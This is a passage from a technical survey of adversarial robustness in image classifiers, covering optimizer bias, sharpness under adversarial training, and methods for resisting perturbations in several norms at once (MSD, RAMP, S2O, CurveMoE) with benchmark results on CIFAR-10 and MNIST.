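The update becomes nearly proportional to the gradient only when the gradient's norm is well below $10^{-7}/485$, about $2\times10^{-10}$. Real networks are seldom trained that far, so the theorem is of little use for predicting the solution a network reaches after 100 epochs. For the logistic loss with inputs of norm 1, the theorem also requires a step size below about $8\times10^{-10}$ at the default settings, though the condition for the exponential loss is far less strict.

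Removing the constant doesn't necessarily bring the spectral bias back. For a single training input with singular values 2 and 1, the ratio of the solution's singular values is 2 for the Frobenius solution and 1 for the spectral solution. Five iterations of the standard polynomial give a ratio between 0.56 and 0.75, so the smaller singular value of the data gets the larger weight. The standard polynomial doesn't converge to the polar factor after any number of iterations, but the cubic iteration given earlier does. Wu and colleagues use the cubic iteration to recover the spectral margin, letting the number of iterations grow with the logarithm of training time. At step one million, their schedule requires 69 iterations instead of five. For the standard polynomial, they need a randomized constant that depends on the gradient's norm, and they leave the case of a fixed constant open.

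This is consistent with the ceiling of Yan and colleagues, which depends on the size of each update and holds even if the singular values are uneven. But it weakens the idea that Muon's results in adversarial training reflect a spectral margin. Wu and colleagues study ordinary full-batch training of linear models without weight decay, whereas Yan and colleagues use mini-batches, attacks and weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing without limit, so neither the spectral nor the Frobenius theorem applies to their runs.

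### Sharpness during training

The optimizer's path also depends on the curvature of the loss. For a one-dimensional loss with second derivative $h$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta h$, so the iterates diverge once $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In a network, the corresponding quantity is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

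In ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. Cohen and colleagues described this behaviour in 2021 and called it the edge of stability. Feng and Paudice ran similar experiments with adversarial training and found that, after the initial rise, the sharpness oscillates but falls over time to well below $2/\eta$. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with the squared loss and FGSM attacks, and saw the same pattern with l2 attacks.

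The effect on sharpness depends on perturbations that raise the loss. Changing the training inputs at every step, and so changing the loss, is not enough to produce it. Feng and Paudice tested this by replacing the attacks on a convolutional network with small random perturbations, and the sharpness then behaved as in ordinary training.

They also analyze a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which predicts $b(a+z)$ for an input $z$. The only training example has input 0 and target 0. Near the minimum, the ordinary loss is $\tfrac12a^2b^2$, which is zero whenever either parameter is zero. From starting points that are too sharp for the step size, gradient descent ends at $a=0$ with $b^2$, which is the sharpness there, just below $2/\eta$. An attack of radius $\varepsilon$ on the input changes the loss to

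$$\tfrac12\,(|a|+\varepsilon)^2\,b^2 ,$$

which is zero only when $b=0$. The sharpness at such a point is $(|a|+\varepsilon)^2$. This could be large, but Feng and Paudice prove that $a$ ends up no larger than the order of $\sqrt\eta$, so the final sharpness is of order $\eta+\varepsilon^2$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and taking $|a|=\sqrt\eta$, it is 0.04, compared with about 200 in ordinary training.

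In this model, $b$ is also the derivative of the prediction with respect to the input. After ordinary training, the model's input sensitivity is about 14. Adversarial training removes both this sensitivity and the curvature that the sensitivity caused. It is unknown whether the same link between sensitivity and curvature explains what happens in neural networks, and Feng and Paudice say that a general mechanism is still missing.

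A step can raise the worst-case loss even when sharpness is low. Feng and Paudice compute the second derivatives with the attacked inputs held fixed, as is standard, because differentiating through the attack would take far too much computation. This measure therefore doesn't capture jumps from one worst perturbation to another, which repeatedly raise the loss in their linear construction.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is designed to reduce sharpness directly, did well in the experiments of Yan and colleagues. It moves the weights a short way in a direction that increases the loss, then computes the gradient for the update there. With l-infinity training on WRN-34-10, SAM reached 46.08% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint and 46.20% at the end, while Muon fell from 46.71% to 43.81% and SGD from 44.11% to 37.23%. Computing the extra gradient made training about 12% longer than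 with Muon in the one comparison they report, which used l2 training. On ViT-B, however, SAM's best checkpoint was about three points below SGD's, so its clearer benefit is that robustness doesn't decline late in training.

### Which linear predictions hold up

The network experiments don't support the linear theory's most specific prediction, that an optimizer does best against the attack whose norm is dual to its own. Under l-infinity attacks, sign gradient descent beat gradient descent on one task and lost to it on another. Muon's advantage over SGD also hardly depends on the attack. At the last checkpoint of WRN-34-10, with the same norm in training and testing, the advantage is 6.6 points for l-infinity, 7.1 for l1 and 6.3 for l2. It therefore looks more like the result of a general difference in training than of a match between two norms.

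A weaker prediction from linear models has held up better. Tsilivis and colleagues found that, in both kinds of network, the choice of optimizer can matter much more under attack than in ordinary training. The linear theory also predicts that this difference disappears at the largest radius at which the data remain separable. It did not disappear in their networks, but nobody knows how to compute that radius for a network, so the tested radii may have been too small.

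The preference for a small parameter norm has been proved for homogeneous networks, though the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be a global optimum. The theorem doesn't cover networks with bias terms throughout, such as the convolutional networks on MNIST, or training runs that stop long before the loss approaches zero. Testing the pairing of norms properly would require training the same network on the same task with several weight norms for each perturbation norm, and tuning the learning rate separately for every optimizer.

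## Training against one norm and facing another

An attacker doesn't have to use the norm a model was trained against. A network trained on l-infinity perturbations, which change every pixel slightly, may face an attacker who completely changes a dozen pixel values and leaves the rest alone.

### What the norm inequalities guarantee

A model that resists every change in one ball also resists every change in any ball that fits inside it, whatever norm defines the inner ball. For $p \le q$, every vector with $d$ entries satisfies

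$$\|v\|_q \;\le\; \|v\|_p \;\le\; d^{\,1/p-1/q}\,\|v\|_q .$$

The left inequality implies that a model robust to l-infinity changes of size $\varepsilon$ is also robust to l2 and l1 changes of that size. The right one implies that a model robust to l2 changes of size $\varepsilon$ is also robust to l-infinity changes of size $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$. The table gives the guaranteed radii for images with 3,072 entries and, in brackets, the percentage of the usual CIFAR-10 radius.

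| Model resists | Guaranteed l-infinity radius | Guaranteed l2 radius | Guaranteed l1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 (6%) | 0.031 (0.3%) |
| l2, 0.5 | 0.009 (29%) | 0.5 | 0.5 (4%) |
| l1, 12 | 0.004 (12%) | 0.22 (43%) | 12 |

These are the largest l1 and l2 radii that fit inside the l-infinity ball, because changing a single entry by 0.032 leaves that ball with an l1 and l2 size of only 0.032. Training at a larger l-infinity radius doesn't help much. To guarantee the usual l2 radius of 0.5, a model would have to resist l-infinity changes of 0.5, which are large enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey.

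A linear classifier that resists every perturbation in both the l1 and the l-infinity ball also resists every perturbation in the convex hull of their union, because a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull. At radii of 12 and 8/255, this hull contains the l2 ball of radius $\sqrt{12\times 8/255}\approx 0.61$, by the same inequality that earlier ruled out the l2 attack as the strongest of the three. A nonlinear classifier can resist both balls and still fail elsewhere in the hull.

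### How much robustness carries over in practice

Maini and colleagues trained each network against attacks in one norm and tested it against attacks in all three. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. The last column gives accuracy against the union of the three balls, or union accuracy, which counts only images classified correctly under every attack. The l-infinity, l2 and l1 radii were 0.3, 2 and 10 for MNIST and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for CIFAR-10.

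| Dataset and training norm | l-infinity attacks | l2 attacks | l1 attacks | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity | 90.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| MNIST, l2 | 0.4 | 69.2 | 43.4 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, l1 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Some of this transfer goes far beyond the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, the network trained against l-infinity attacks did almost as well against l2 attacks as the network trained on them, although the guarantee covers only 6% of the l2 attack radius. But its accuracy under l1 attacks was 16.0%, about a third of its accuracy under l-infinity attacks.

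The last row shouldn't count as evidence that l1 robustness never transfers. That network hardly resisted l1 attacks either, because its gradients had become misleading, which weakened the gradient-based attack used in training. Tramèr and Boneh trained a larger network on their SLIDE attack at a smaller l1 radius (2000/255, or about 7.8). It kept 66.2% accuracy under l1 attacks and 53.4% under l-infinity attacks of 4/255. Training on l-infinity attacks instead gave 71.0% accuracy under l-infinity attacks and only 16.4% under l1 attacks.

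Newer models are still weak against l1 attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, in several norms. Accuracy in a model's worst norm was on average 23.5 percentage points below its l-infinity accuracy, and l1 was consistently the worst norm for models trained on l-infinity.

### Why one classifier may not resist both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh argue that some of this loss is unavoidable for certain data. They use a data model by Tsipras and colleagues with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, which are equally likely. Each input has $d+1$ features of two kinds:

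- a strong feature $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise;
- weak features $x_1,\dots,x_d$, which are independent normal variables with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt d$ for a constant $\alpha$.

Each weak feature alone provides almost no information about the class. With $d=3072$ and $\alpha=2$, each has a mean of only $\pm0.036$, but the sign of their sum gives the correct class 97.7% of the time. Let $p_0=0.95$, so that the sign of $x_0$ alone is correct 95% of the time.

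An l-infinity attacker with radius $2\eta$, or 0.072 here, can shift every weak feature from mean $\eta y$ to mean $-\eta y$. The accuracy of the sum then falls to 2.3%, while $x_0$ hardly moves. An l1 attacker with radius 2 can reverse $x_0$ completely, but can change the sum of the weak features by at most 2. The sum is typically about 111, so its accuracy falls only to 97.5%. The feature to rely on therefore depends on the attack. The same conflict arises in linear models, where putting weight on few features helps against l-infinity attacks and spreading it helps against l1 attacks.

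Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can resist both attacks, even by combining the two kinds of feature. At these radii, any classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 1/2, so it does no better than one that always gives the same answer.

The result follows from comparing two attacked examples. When the l-infinity attacker reverses the weak features of a positive example, its strong feature is still $+1$ with probability $p_0$, and its weak features have mean $-\eta$. When the l1 attacker reverses the strong feature of a negative example, that feature becomes $+1$ with probability $p_0$, and the weak features still have mean $-\eta$. The two attacked examples have the same distribution, so the classifier is right about one as often as it is wrong about the other. The same holds with the classes exchanged. The accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to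 1, and stronger attacks can only lower them.

The proof works only if the radii are large enough to reverse each kind of feature. Tramèr and Boneh show that at some smaller radii, a nonlinear classifier can resist any perturbation in the union of the two balls. The proof also depends on the strong feature occupying a single coordinate. If the input contained ten copies of $x_0$, neither an l1 attacker with a budget of 2 nor an l-infinity attacker could overturn a majority vote among them.

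Real images are much more complicated than this, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that the theorem applies to them. They hypothesize that networks learn superficial statistics of the data that share some properties with the weak features.

### Averaging the attacks or taking the worst

Tramèr and Boneh also proposed two ways to train against several norms. Both run a separate attack for each norm, which gives perturbations $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ of the same input. The "avg" scheme trains on all of them and the "max" scheme only on the most damaging one:

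$$\text{avg: } \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n L(w,x+\delta_k,y), \qquad \text{max: } \max_{k}\, L(w,x+\delta_k,y).$$

The max scheme approximates the worst-case loss over the union of the balls. In the avg scheme, low losses in some norms can offset a high loss in another. In both schemes, the attack computation grows in proportion to the number of norms.

On CIFAR-10 with l-infinity and l1 attacks, the max scheme reached 61.1% union accuracy and the avg scheme 59.4%. The networks trained separately against each attack reached 71.0% on l-infinity and 66.2% on l1, so a single network with no trade-off could have reached 66.2%. Networks from both schemes classified every attacked training image correctly, so the drop in accuracy appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorized more because they did not learn features that resist both attacks.

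On MNIST, with all three norms, the max scheme reached only 52.4%, although separate networks each reached at least 71.8% in their own norm. Gradient masking was part of the cause. Most pixels of an MNIST image are exactly zero, and networks trained on l-infinity attacks learn first-layer filters that output zero until a pixel exceeds roughly the training radius. An l1 or l2 attacker can push a black pixel past that threshold, which an l-infinity attacker can't, but PGD doesn't find the change because the gradient below the threshold is zero. Maini and colleagues' l-infinity network kept 61.8% accuracy under l1 PGD but only 5.3% under the pointwise attack, which needs no gradients. Tramèr and Boneh found that the avg and max networks learned the same thresholds, and so seemed more robust to l1 and l2 attacks during training than they were.

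### Multi Steepest Descent

Maini and colleagues moved the choice between norms inside the attack. Their method, Multi Steepest Descent (MSD), builds a single perturbation $\delta$, starting from zero. Each iteration

1. computes the gradient of the loss at the current input $x+\delta$;
2. takes the steepest-ascent step from $\delta$ for every norm, each with its own step size;
3. projects each result onto the ball of its own norm;
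4. computes the loss at each of these candidates and keeps the one with the highest loss as the new $\delta$.

After the last iteration, the optimizer updates the weights on the final perturbation, as in ordinary PGD training.

The max scheme runs each attack to the end and compares only the final results, so an l1 attack doesn't use what the l-infinity attack finds. In MSD, every candidate starts from the same perturbation, and an l1 step can follow an l-infinity step. If each attack found the true maximum in its ball, the max scheme would be exact and MSD couldn't improve on it. Any advantage has to come from a better search, because the final perturbation still lies in one of the balls.

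MSD also needs fewer gradients than the max scheme. On CIFAR-10, the max scheme's separate attacks used a total of 140 input gradients for each weight update. MSD used 50, one per step, because each gradient served all three norms, although each step also had to evaluate the loss for three candidates.

The step sizes influence which norm's step is chosen. On CIFAR-10 they were 0.003 for l-infinity, 0.02 for l2 and 1 for l1. As with the radii, a gradient spread over many entries favours the l-infinity step. With these step sizes, that happens when more than about 333 entries share the gradient equally, and doubling the l-infinity step size would halve that number. Maini and colleagues could therefore correct a bias towards one norm by changing the relative step sizes, which didn't work for the other two schemes.

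MSD can combine norms most freely early in the attack. One l-infinity step that changes all 3,072 entries by 0.003 has an l1 size of 9.2 and an l2 size of 0.17, so the perturbation is still inside all three balls. A second step in the same direction takes it out of the l1 ball, and a fourth takes it out of the l2 ball. Once every entry has reached 0.03, the l1 size is 92, and an l1 projection would remove almost seven eighths of it. Switching norms that late would probably lower the loss, so MSD wouldn't switch.

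### Results from 2020

The table gives Maini and colleagues' results at the same radii as before, again in percent.

| Training | MNIST, union | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | CIFAR-10, l2 | CIFAR-10, l1 | CIFAR-10, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| avg | 34.9 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| max | 42.1 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| MSD | 58.4 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the model trained with MSD was 2.7 points less accurate under l-infinity attacks than a model trained on l-infinity alone, but 37 points more accurate under l1 attacks. When it classified an image correctly under the l-infinity attacks, it nearly always did so under the other attacks too. Any trade-off at these radii is much milder than the one in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem.

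The max scheme beat the avg scheme on MNIST and lost to it on CIFAR-10. Both needed adjustments to their training to do this well. For CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues trained both schemes with an l2 radius of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and on MNIST they stopped the max run after four epochs, before it became biased towards l-infinity. In their search over MNIST settings, the max scheme passed 40% union accuracy in only a tenth of runs, while MSD passed 50% in about 40% of runs.

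MSD's lead was smaller under Tramèr and Boneh's conditions. With a comparable network, two norms and radii of 4/255 and 2000/255, it reached 63.2% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for the max scheme. This evaluation didn't restart the attacks from different points, and Maini and colleagues found that up to ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points for all of their models.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

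Later methods often train on fewer norms at a time. Some draw one norm at random for each batch, as Yan and colleagues did in their alternating runs with Muon. This takes about as much compute as training on a single norm. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) train only on l1 and l-infinity attacks, reasoning that the l2 ball lies mostly inside the convex hull of the l1 and l-infinity balls. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii it lies entirely inside, since its radius is 0.5 and the hull contains an l2 ball of radius 0.61.

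Jiang and Singh's method, RAMP, is based on the observation that a network trained on l-infinity attacks loses much of its l-infinity robustness within one epoch of fine-tuning on l1 attacks. RAMP therefore adds a penalty to the max loss. For images that the network classifies correctly under the l-infinity attack, the penalty pulls its predicted probabilities under the l1 attack towards those under the l-infinity attack. To protect accuracy on unaltered images, RAMP also mixes in the parts of ordinary training updates that agree with the adversarial ones. Jiang and Singh report up to 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, and 44.6% for an 18-layer residual network trained from scratch. The second figure is lower than MSD's 47.0%, but it was measured with AutoAttack, a different set of attacks, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

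*S2O* (2026) appears to report the highest CIFAR-10 union accuracies from 2025 and 2026. It combines RAMP with a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. With an 18-layer residual network and l-infinity, l2 and l1 radii of 2/255, 0.5 and 12, the combination reached 59.9%, compared with 59.1% for RAMP alone and 56.4% for Tramèr and Boneh's approach. These accuracies are so high largely because the l-infinity radius is a quarter of the usual 8/255. At radii of 8/255, 1.5 and 12, the combination reached 37.5% and RAMP alone reached 37.1%.

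The norm that limits union accuracy depends on the radii. In the first setting, union accuracy equals the l1 accuracy. In the second, it nearly equals the l2 accuracy of 37.6%, because an l2 ball of radius 1.5 extends far outside the hull of the other two balls. Penalizing weight correlations added less than a percentage point in both settings, so most of the progress over older methods comes from RAMP.

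Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, use several sets of weights instead of training one set to resist attacks in every norm. They train one network on l1 attacks and another on l-infinity attacks, then connect the two by a curve in weight space, using MSD to make the networks along the curve robust to all three norms. They take a few layers from different points on the curve as "experts", and a small router picks one expert per layer for each input. Because an attacker could steer an input to an expert that is weak in the attacker's norm, Zhang and Wang only use points on the curve whose worst-norm accuracy is within two percentage points of the best.

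Zhang and Wang compare this with MSD and with an earlier method that uses a single network from such a curve. On CIFAR-100, at radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12, union accuracy was 2.37 percentage points higher than for the better of those two methods. On ImageNet-100, at radii of 4/255, 2 and 75, the gain was 2.13 points. The comparison with MSD doesn't isolate the benefit of the experts, because Zhang and Wang also train two complete networks before the curve.

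Accuracy against a single kind of attack is much higher. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) puts the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for a network trained on 300 million generated images. *S2O*'s multi-norm experiments used a far smaller network and no generated images, so the gap reflects scale as well as the number of norms. Figures labelled "union" also need checking. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, uses the word for the average of l-infinity and l2 accuracy, which is never lower than the true union accuracy.

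### Norms and what people notice

Even robustness to all three norms doesn't cover many changes that people would barely notice. Suppose a vertical white stroke in an MNIST digit, 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel to the side. Nobody would read the digit differently, but one column of pixels turns white and another turns black, so 40 entries change by 1. The change has l-infinity size 1, l2 size 6.3 and l1 size 40, each more than three times the radius that Maini and colleagues used.

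Tramèr and Boneh attacked their l-infinity networks with shifts of up to three pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 91.4% under l-infinity attacks to 0.2% under shifts and rotations. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 71.0% to 8.9%. Networks trained on shifts and rotations had no l-infinity robustness. In a variant of their data model, the two kinds of attack are almost as incompatible as l1 and l-infinity. An attacker who can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions can hide it among the weak ones, and the average error over the two kinds of attack is at least 1/2 minus a term of order $1/\sqrt N$.

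Training on both l-infinity perturbations and rotations or shifts with the max scheme gave 65.7% union accuracy on CIFAR-10. But an attacker who combined a smaller rotation or shift with a smaller l-infinity perturbation reduced this to 56.0%. Mixing l1 and l-infinity perturbations in the same way lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This difference fits the convex-hull argument for linear classifiers, which doesn't extend to rotations.

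Norm balls can also contain changes that people notice. An l1 budget of 12 allows a dozen pixel values to change completely, which would be visible on a plain background. So a norm can be too strict and too lenient at once, and no choice of $p$ or radius corrects both errors.

The usual reply is that a norm ball is a minimum requirement and was never meant to model human vision. The requirement is also precise enough that two groups can run the same attacks at the same radius and compare results, while "changes nobody would notice" has no agreed boundary.

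This reply justifies testing in a norm more than training in one. A model that fails the test is unreliable, but the rotation results show that passing may imply little. Researchers have therefore added other tests. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) also attacks CIFAR-10 networks with spatial distortions, changes of colour and artificial snow. Some evidence suggests that training on several norms helps with such changes. Jiang and Singh report that networks trained with RAMP kept 26.1% accuracy against a union of attacks not used in training, and 75.5% on images with common corruptions.
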